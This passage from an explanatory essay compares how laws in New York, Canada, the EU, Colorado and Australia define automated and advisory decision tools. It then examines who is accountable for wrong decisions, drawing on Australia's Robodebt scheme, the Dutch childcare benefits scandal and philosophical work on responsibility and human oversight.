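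People who favour narrow coverage argue that the law need not regulate every tool an official might use, because the EU and UK tests of meaningful involvement are already meant to identify officials who sign without reading. But a claimant relying on such a test needs evidence of how the official works, and usually has only the official's letter. The tests also don't help when an official reads the file carefully and still trusts a wrong score.

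Advice sometimes has only a small effect. In Dane County, seeing the bail recommendation made judges only slightly more likely to agree with it. Officials also take advice from colleagues and textbooks, and agencies don't have to assess a textbook's impact. But software repeats the same error in every case, as the Dutch probation software did for years, while a colleague's bad hunch affects only the few cases she hears about. This is a good reason to inspect a widely used score, even if many of its readers would have resisted it.

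A more serious objection is that wide coverage would take too much work. Suppose an agency has 400 tools that assist decisions, and only 20 of them could seriously harm anyone. If a full assessment takes 40 hours, assessing all 400 takes 16,000 hours, or about ten people working for a year. Assessing only those 20 would take 800 hours. An agency that has to assess every tool may do every assessment badly, or go back to slower manual methods that no law covers.

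Supporters of wide coverage can reply that a law doesn't have to treat every tool alike. If the agency spends half an hour listing each tool and fully assesses only the 20, the work takes 1,000 hours. A journalist could then read the public list and ask why a fraud score was not among the 20. A narrow law would produce no list, so nobody outside the agency would know what it had left out.

Who rates the tools remains a problem, because an agency has an obvious reason to rate its own software as minor, and the half-hour entry may reveal little. Wide coverage with graded duties still seems the better design, but only if someone independent checks a sample of the low ratings.

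### New York's hiring law

New York City's law on hiring software takes a middle position. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers that use an automated employment decision tool to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and notify candidates (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) quotes the start of the definition, which covers computational processes derived from machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics. The tool must also produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation, that serves to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

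So the law covers advice, but only influential advice. Under the city's rules, a tool reaches the threshold in any of three situations:

- the employer relies on the output alone;
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion from other factors, including a person's judgment.

This law would still cover the employer whose clerk approved 200 scores a day, because that employer in effect relies on the scores alone. A more careful employer could easily avoid the law. If it ranks applicants with a weight of 40 per cent for the software's score, 35 for an interview and 25 for a written test, the law applies because the score counts most. If it changes the weights to 40, 40 and 20, the law no longer applies because the score doesn't outweigh *every* other criterion, although the score's own weight is unchanged.

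Many employers use no written weights. A manager who reads a score and then interviews the candidate may not know which mattered more. A sentencing law with the same threshold would probably not have covered the COMPAS score in Eric Loomis's case, since the judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. The threshold depends on how much the score influenced the decision, which the person using it knows best and can easily understate.

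For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, which is under 5 per cent of the employers in each case. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have concluded that theirs fell below the threshold. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that ignored the law, which is what the researchers meant by "null compliance".

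The state comptroller, who audits public bodies, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one instance of non-compliance among 32 companies. The comptroller's team found 17 potential instances, according to RiskTemplate. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its reviews. The comptroller's notice, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Job applicants were often unaware of the tools and so had no reason to complain.

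Both studies suggest that a threshold based on influence is hard to enforce from outside. Neither shows that a wider definition would have worked, because a department that can't find the tools would have missed them under any definition. But wider coverage would have made enforcement simpler once investigators had found a tool that scored applicants, because the employer could not have argued about how much the score counted.

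Illinois puts less emphasis on audits. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe amendments to its human rights law, in effect since 1 January 2026, that prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require notice of its use. A rejected applicant can complain about a discriminatory result even if the employer never commissioned an audit, but she still has to find out that the employer used AI.

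### Canada and the EU

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes close to combining wide coverage with graded duties. It took effect in April 2019, and federal departments had to comply from April 2020. In the wording Richardson quotes, it covers technology that "either assists or replaces" human judgment, and its list of techniques includes rules-based systems as well as machine learning. It can therefore cover both a program that applies a written income limit and a statistical score that an official only consults.

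The directive limits the burden on departments in two ways. It covers only administrative decisions about people and businesses, so it doesn't apply to a system that controls a building's heating. Its requirements also depend on a system's likely effects, which the department assesses with a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The questionnaire places each system at one of four levels. At the lower two, the system may make the decision without direct human involvement. At the upper two, a person must make the final decision, and the department must meet stricter requirements for review and explanation. Having an official sign the result doesn't take a system outside the directive, because the directive itself requires a person to make the final decision at the upper levels.

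The EU's AI Act also requires human involvement, but the requirement depends on what a system is used for. The Act's list of "high-risk" uses includes recruitment, exams, credit scoring, public benefits, migration, policing and the courts. Its definition of an AI system lists recommendations and predictions as possible outputs, so a system with a listed use can be high-risk even if a person always makes the decision. The bank's model of past borrowers would normally be high-risk when it estimates the gardener's risk of default, even if the loan officer reads her file carefully.

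The Act doesn't treat a listed system as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it doesn't "materially" influence a decision. Exempt systems include programs that perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type, and programs that polish work a person has already finished. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Most scores about individuals involve profiling, so a vendor can't avoid the Act by calling its score advice.

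The maker of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They need to be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard or reverse the output;
- stop the system.

Human review can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the AI Act requires it for high-risk systems. The organisation using the system must assign the review to people with the right training and authority.

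These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July have postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

One part of the Act that already applies does depend on whether a tool only advises. Since February 2025 it has banned predictions that a person will commit a crime when those predictions rest *solely* on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover a system that supports a human assessment already based on objective facts connected to a crime. The distinction makes sense here, since a ban needs tighter limits than a duty to keep records, but it again raises the question of how much the human assessment contributed.

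### Colorado and Australia

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, signed in 2024, used another test of influence. It covered AI systems that make a "consequential decision", on matters such as jobs, loans or housing, or are a "substantial factor" in one. An AI output was a substantial factor if it helped with the decision and was *capable* of altering the outcome. Lawmakers later postponed the law's start date from February to June 2026 and kept debating revisions, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of drafting than as a guide to employers' current duties.

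Under Colorado's 2024 test, an employer can't keep a tool outside the law just by giving it less weight than other factors. Suppose an applicant needs 70 points for an interview and has 66 from her form and written test. The software can add up to five points, so it could decide her case even though it is the least important factor. Colorado's test would cover this tool, while New York's threshold would exclude it. The drawback of Colorado's test is that almost any advice could change a close decision, so "substantial" excludes much less than it seems to.

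Australia has chosen a lighter duty that covers more tools, including some that only advise. From 10 December 2026, organisations under its Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies if they use a computer program to make certain decisions, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making them. The duty applies when the program uses personal information and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must list the decisions that programs make alone separately from those they only help with.

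A tool doesn't need to use AI to be covered, so a fixed formula in a spreadsheet can count. Such broad coverage is easier to justify than it would be under a law that required yearly audits, since the organisation only has to add a few lines to a policy. The benefit is also small, because a rejected applicant might learn from the policy that the company uses software to help choose staff, but not how the software assessed her application.

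### A thermostat, a paper form and a sentencing score

Three examples show what each definition covers. The thermostat is a digital one in a public library, the paper score is Burgess's parole table, and the sentencing score is computer-generated, like COMPAS. The answers ignore which public bodies each law binds. A Canadian directive, for example, doesn't apply to a judge in Wisconsin.

| Definition | Thermostat | Paper score | Sentencing score |
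|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 49 | Arguably | No | Yes |
| Richardson, broad | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Richardson, narrow | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | No | No, hiring and promotion only | No, hiring and promotion only |
| Canada's directive | No | Arguably | Yes |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | No | No | Yes, if it is an AI system |
| Colorado, 2024 text | No | No | No, sentencing isn't on its list |
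| Australia's disclosure duty | No | No | Yes |

The thermostat is a problem only for the widest definitions. Under Local Law 49, it is a computerised algorithm that makes a decision, and library users feel the result. Richardson's narrow definition probably excludes it because a slightly cold reading room doesn't affect anyone's rights or safety. That reason would not exclude a thermostat in a prison cell during a heatwave, which seems correct. The word "automated" doesn't explain which tools the narrow definition covers, since the thermostat acts without any human and the sentencing score does not.

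With the sentencing score, by contrast, a judge always makes the decision. A rule limited to solely automated decisions would normally not cover the score unless a court treated the score itself as the decision, as in the SCHUFA case. Most of the wider definitions include it. In the EU, coverage could still depend on whether simple regression counts as AI, which is disputed, because the list of high-risk uses applies only to AI systems.

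These laws mostly don't cover scores worked out on paper, because they require a computer, a program or an AI system. Burgess's estimate for a prisoner at Joliet would have been just as good or bad if a program had printed it. A nurse or caseworker can still add up a short checklist by hand, and the total can determine who gets a hospital bed or a place in a shelter, though few agencies today would give up their software to avoid a law. If the purpose is to protect people from bad scores, a definition that includes paper, as Richardson's does, makes more sense than one that requires a computer.

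## Who answers for a wrong decision?

Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision, correct it and bear consequences for it. If a scorer at Joliet put a prisoner in the wrong category, the man lost a point and perhaps his parole, even though nobody had used a computer. He needed someone to explain and correct the mistake as much as a defendant with a faulty COMPAS score does. Accountability is different from blame, though people often confuse the two. A bank may owe a customer a correct decision even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

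### One refused loan

Suppose the gardener who wanted £12,000 for a van applies again, but a credit agency has mixed up two files and added another woman's unpaid debts to hers. On her own record, the bank's model would estimate a 7 per cent risk that she won't repay, below the bank's threshold of 10 per cent. With the added debts, the estimate is 14 per cent, so the program recommends refusal, and the loan officer agrees.

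Several people *caused* this refusal. The agency mixed up the files, a committee at the bank chose the threshold, the model's builder weighted unpaid debts heavily, and the officer clicked "refuse". If any of them had acted differently, the gardener might have got her loan.

Somebody is *to blame* only if they fell short of what others could reasonably expect. Even a careful agency might confuse the two women if they have the same name and date of birth and once lived in the same street. But the agency has no such excuse if the gardener has already written to it twice about the debts.

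*Legal liability* depends on what a statute or contract requires, so a company can be liable even when nobody behaved badly, or escape liability when somebody did. Under the GDPR and its UK version, people can claim compensation for harm from unlawful use of their data. If several organisations are responsible for the same unlawful processing, the victim can claim the full amount from any one of them without working out how much each was at fault. That organisation can then recover the others' shares from them.

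The gardener usually cares most about the *duty to explain and repair*, and the bank can fulfil it without settling the other questions. It can tell her about the debts, reopen her application and lend her the money while its lawyers argue with the agency.

| Who could answer | What they contributed | When they would deserve blame | What they can repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's committee, which wrote the rule | The 10 per cent threshold | It never checked whom the threshold would exclude | The threshold |
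| Credit agency, which supplied the data | The mixed-up file | It ignored her complaints | Her file, and the copies other lenders hold |
| Builder of the model | The weight on unpaid debts | It knew that files often get mixed up and didn't warn the bank | The model |
| Bank, which adopted the system | The decision to rely on the score | It gave applicants no way to challenge the data | The refusal |
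| Loan officer, who signed | Her agreement | She had time to notice that the debts belonged to someone else | This refusal, if the bank lets her |

Only the agency can stop the debts from reaching the next lender, and only the bank can reverse its refusal. Each can therefore truthfully refer the gardener to the other, and she may spend weeks calling both. The bank should be the first to handle her complaint because it made the decision and chose the agency.

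The builder of the model may have influenced thousands of loans without meeting any of the applicants. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) point out that one system can give several parties power over people, including the firms and specialists who design it and the staff who use it. Outside experts may end up making policy without authorisation. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that each new power of this kind needs its own justification, even if the system's results are fair.

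### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the rule itself was wrong. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services used it to look for people who had been overpaid benefits because they hadn't reported all their wages. The scheme processed a lot of data but wasn't data-driven in the sense used here, because officials wrote its formula rather than deriving it from past cases of overpayment.

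Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, while the scheme worked from income for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the process had these steps:

1. Take the person's yearly employment income from tax office records.
2. Spread it evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. Compare the average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
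4. If the average was higher, invite the person to prove that the report was correct.
5. If the person didn't prove it, demand repayment.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no earnings. To keep the sums simple, say the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$100.

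Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000, or A$26,000. The program spreads this evenly over 26 fortnights, so it counts her as earning A$1,000 a fortnight while she was unemployed. A person with those earnings would lose half of A$900, or A$450, and receive only A$50. The program therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

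Another woman might have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, claimed benefits for the same 13 fortnights and reported no earnings. Her yearly income would also be A$26,000, and the program would also demand A$5,850, this time correctly. Yearly income alone doesn't show which demand is correct. Averaging works tolerably for people with steady wages. But Peter Whiteford, who studied it for the official inquiry, wrote on the policy site Austaxpolicy that it is unlikely to suit people without standard full-time hours. It is especially bad for students, because the academic year doesn't match the tax year.

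Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but the inquiry found that they did so "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and other supporting information, according to the lawyers' magazine LSJ. Robodebt made averaging routine and left the recipient to disprove the debt. The scheme covered tax years back to 2010–11, so she might have to find payslips from a café that had closed years before. If she couldn't, the government could take the money from her later benefits, tax refund or bank account.

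### Who answered for Robodebt

According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Justice Murphy called this "a massive failure of public administration". He said that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable, but he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful.

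His judgment also shows how much blame and legal liability can differ. He thought the victims' negligence claims were weak, partly because he doubted that the government owed them a legal duty of care. Those who had paid had a much stronger claim to get their money back, because the government had no right to it, even if its mistake was honest. The 2021 settlement cancelled the unlawful debts of the roughly 52,000 people who had paid nothing, but gave them no compensation.

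The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the Department of Social Services had advised that the proposed averaging was unlawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem. When the Ombudsman investigated in 2017, officials gave a misleading account of the legal advice, and the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was lawful. The scheme continued until the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that it was unlawful.

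The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. Its inspector then found that the anti-corruption commission's head had committed "officer misconduct" by not fully removing himself from that decision, according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia’s anti-corruption body fell at the first*. A new investigation began in April 2025.

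In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the Cabinet submission was being prepared, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. The commission referred nobody to prosecutors, because key admissions from its own investigation are inadmissible in a criminal trial and the remaining evidence was too weak.

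The compensation increased as more evidence emerged. The 2021 settlement was for A$112 million, on top of refunds. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) replaced it with a new settlement that added A$475 million in compensation and up to A$73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. The victims had added a claim for misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who know they are acting unlawfully or are recklessly indifferent to whether they are. The new settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone the government had pursued. Because the parties settled, no court has tried the misfeasance claim.

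The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This figure seems to include cancelled debts that the government had never collected, since A$1.763 billion plus the two settlements comes to about A$2.42 billion. Refunds and settlements alone come to roughly A$1.4 billion, which is paid by the public rather than by the officials who designed the scheme.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

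In the Netherlands, officials reviewed the cases a computer selected, and thousands of families still suffered. The Dutch tax office pays childcare allowances in advance and checks later whether the parents were entitled to them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a risk model that the office used from 2013 to choose applications for review. The model was trained on earlier applications and scored each new one partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then examined the highest-scoring applications by hand but could not see why the model had picked them.

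The selection was therefore data-driven, but the model didn't take away anybody's allowance, so the decision was not solely automated, at least formally. Much of the harm came from the rules that officials applied next. If a parent had received €9,000 and couldn't prove that she had paid the last €400 of her own share of the childcare costs, the tax office could reclaim the whole €9,000. The office also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which prevented them from repaying in affordable instalments. Other families never went through the model, because investigators who suspected a childminding agency of fraud treated all its customers as suspects.

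In December 2020, a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It held responsible the tax office, successive ministers, the parliament that had passed such a strict law, and the administrative courts that had upheld the harsh reading of it for years. The government resigned in January 2021, but the prime minister, Mark Rutte, returned to office after the next election. Prosecutors decided not to pursue the tax office, partly because the state has immunity. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, but the money stayed within the state.

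The state promised each wronged parent at least €30,000 and cancelled many of their debts. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, so the basic payments alone would come to about €1.2 billion. A fixed sum spares parents from proving their losses a second time to the authority that had disbelieved them. But it doesn't cover the loss of a house, and parents who lost more than the fixed sum have had to go through a much slower procedure.

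More human checking would probably have prevented many false debts in Australia, because a clerk could have phoned the employer to find out when the woman had worked. In the Netherlands, officials did review the flagged files, but they were applying an unjust rule. Someone had to change that rule, and even a conscientious reviewer didn't have the authority to do it.

### Machines that nobody can predict

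Some philosophers think that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias made the standard argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible only for what they could foresee and control. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict what it will do, but a machine that learns from experience may do things that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that it would be unjust to hold either responsible, and that society has to choose between giving up such machines and accepting this responsibility gap.

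Neither scandal fits this description very well. Anyone could have predicted Robodebt's errors with simple arithmetic, and tribunals repeatedly pointed them out. The Dutch model did learn from data, but people decided that nationality should be one of its inputs and that a family missing a receipt should lose its whole allowance.

Using a machine is a choice, even if its behaviour is truly unpredictable. The owner of an excitable dog can't predict whom it will bite, but she knows it may bite somebody. Suppose a bank tests a learning model carefully and checks it every month, but in its third year the model starts rejecting applicants who have moved house twice, for reasons no reasonable test would have revealed. The bank adopted the model, profits from it and can reopen the applications, so it can owe the applicants a remedy even if Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame.

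### Many hands

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described a different difficulty, which she called the problem of many hands. Within organisations, large groups of people build and use software, so a harmful result may come from dozens of small contributions, none of which looks like serious wrongdoing. In Robodebt, officials drafted the proposal, lawyers advised on it, ministers approved it, programmers wrote the code and call-centre staff answered the complaints. Nissenbaum also warned against treating bugs as inevitable, using the computer as a scapegoat, and letting companies own software while disclaiming liability for it.

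She didn't think the problem of many hands made accountability impossible. The practical response is to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong, for instance by naming one official who must confirm that a program is lawful and suspend it if it isn't. The number of people involved also shouldn't excuse individuals. The anti-corruption findings against two Australian officials show that identifiable people can do serious wrong inside a very large group. The Dutch committee's conclusion that all three branches of the state had failed may well be accurate, but it also lets each branch blame the other two.

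### The person who signed

Blame can also fall on a person who had little control over the result. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that this often happens to the human nearest an automated system. In her analogy, the operator absorbs the blame for a failure and protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. She drew on accidents in aviation and nuclear power, where early accounts stressed human error even though the operators had been struggling with confusing instruments.

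The loan officer who had seven minutes to review a twenty-minute file is an obvious person to hold responsible. If the gardener complains, the bank can produce a refusal with the officer's name on it. The bank may not mention that the officer would have had to write a justification to a manager to approve the loan.

But the nearest human is sometimes at fault. An officer who noticed that the debts belonged to a woman with a different date of birth, and refused the loan anyway, deserves some of the blame. If she were never held responsible for what she signed, she would also have less reason to read the file. Elish's argument is best taken as a case for matching a reviewer's responsibility to the authority, information and time she had.

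In Robodebt, the welfare recipient was usually the person who dealt most directly with the system. No official had to sign each debt, so the recipient had to find the error. If she failed, the government treated the debt as hers.

### Can human oversight make things worse?

Ben Green goes further than Elish in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require or encourage officials to oversee algorithms and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. He also argued that the policies cause harm by making the public think a flawed tool is safe because a human checks it, and by shifting responsibility from the agencies and companies that chose the tool to the staff who have to use it.

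Solove and Matsumi, in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, take up Green's point that the policies have two conflicting aims, the consistency of algorithms and the flexibility of people. An official who follows every score adds nothing, while one who often departs from the scores undoes the consistency the tool was bought to provide. The policies seldom tell officials how to choose. Solove and Matsumi also cite an experiment in which the warnings about COMPAS that the Wisconsin court requires had no significant effect on people's decisions.

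Human oversight sometimes works. Judges in Dane County imposed less needless cash bail than the tool alone would have, and child-abuse screeners in Allegheny County noticed some of the wrong scores. Removing reviewers because many perform badly would also remove the good ones. Green's proposal largely avoids this problem because it lets agencies keep human reviewers. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned form of oversight works, and submit both for public approval before using the algorithm. An agency whose oversight works should be able to provide that evidence.

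His proposal would be expensive for small agencies, and evidence from one office may not apply in another. Still, under it the Dutch tax office would have struggled to claim that its reviewers were an effective check on the model when they couldn't see why it had flagged a family.

### Someone to hear reasons

Some people want a person to decide, even when an automated system is reliable and has a good complaints procedure. Suppose a man loses his benefit because he missed an appointment on the day his daughter was in intensive care. The rule has no exception for this, because nobody thought of it. An official can listen to him, believe him and make an exception. Even if she says no, he has at least explained himself to someone who understands what it means to have a sick child.

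Solove and Matsumi defend this view. They argue that emotion can improve decisions about people as well as distort them, and that decisions such as sentencing involve moral choices with no correct answer. They also think inconsistency has some value, because a prejudice does less damage if officials act on it only some of the time.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that any of this justifies a general right. He examines four possible grounds for it:

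- humans might be more accurate;
- people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons;
- machines might fail to treat people as individuals or to reason properly;
- machine decisions might have harmful effects on society more widely, especially on who holds power.

Huq finds that none of them supports such a right in all cases. On accuracy, he cites Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding dangerous water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgment in 2018 and found far fewer dangerous pipes. Humans also take part in every machine decision, since they choose the data and the goal. Huq thinks the real dispute is about when a human takes part, and this changes what a right to a human would mean. An official who hears the man's story before his benefit stops can prevent the harm. An appeal can only undo the harm afterwards,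 and the man has to file one.

Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. In statistics, a risk score is well calibrated if, for example, the outcome occurs for 30 per cent of the people given an estimated risk of 30 per cent. Huq's right would also include due process, privacy and equality. A court applying it could have rejected Robodebt solely because averaging so often gave wrong results, regardless of how many clerks had looked at the letters.

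But calibration alone wouldn't help the gardener. The bank's model could be right on average about the people it scores at 14 per cent and still be wrong to give her that score, because the debts in her file belong to someone else. She needs to be able to tell someone who has the power to act. Huq gives the example of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

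The two sides are closer than they appear. Huq accepts that machines shouldn't make decisions that call for moral judgment, or judge people on qualities nobody can measure, and Solove and Matsumi accept that human decisions are often awful. They disagree mainly about large numbers of fairly routine decisions, such as those on welfare claims. Huq's case seems stronger for the first decision on a claim, and weaker once somebody has a reason the program can't consider. But having a human decide doesn't guarantee mercy. Dutch officials could see that €400 was trivial and still thought the law obliged them to reclaim €9,000.

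### Which duties should depend on the human's role?

Personal blame should depend on what the human did and could have done. An officer who had seven minutes and no access to the original records should answer for much less than one who had an hour and ignored the evidence. The first officer's employer should answer for giving her so little time.

The human's role also determines who can explain the decision. If an official weighed the case herself, she should give her own reasons, including how far she relied on a score. If she only confirmed a program's result, any reasons she gave would be invented afterwards, so the organisation should explain the program instead. If nobody considered the case before the decision took effect, the organisation should also have to provide someone to hear an objection, as the GDPR often requires.

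The other duties should depend on how seriously the decision affects someone. A family that has to repay €9,000 needs the same things whether an official or a program sent the letter:

- notice of the decision and the facts behind it;
- a realistic chance to correct those facts;
- a review by someone who can change the result;
- no debt collection while the dispute continues;
- repayment, with compensation for any further harm, if the decision was wrong.

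The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended several of these. It called for a clear path to review, plain-language explanations of how automated decisions work, published rules and algorithms that independent experts could examine, and a body to monitor and audit such systems. The proposals were for automated decision-making, which made sense after Robodebt, but a law limited to that category might have missed the Dutch scandal, because an official had reviewed the files. The commission also advised that the agency generally shouldn't collect a debt while the recipient disputes it, which applies equally well to both cases.

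Extending these duties to every serious decision would cost money and add paperwork to some decisions that humans make alone. The extra burden on public bodies should often be modest, since many already have to give reasons and hear appeals. Private companies would notice it more. But the duties could be light where little is at stake. For example, a shop that refuses a customer a loyalty card would have almost no duties to her.

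Individual review isn't enough when a program repeats the same error. A chapter in Bednarz and Zalnieriute's *Automated States* (2023) reports that external review corrected only 0.05 per cent of the errors in Robodebt. People needed confidence and spare time to appeal, and the government kept using income averaging after tribunals had repeatedly rejected it. A successful appeal cancelled one person's debt, but the program kept sending the same letter to others. An organisation that loses such a case should therefore have to find everyone affected by the same rule and correct their decisions too, without waiting for them to complain.
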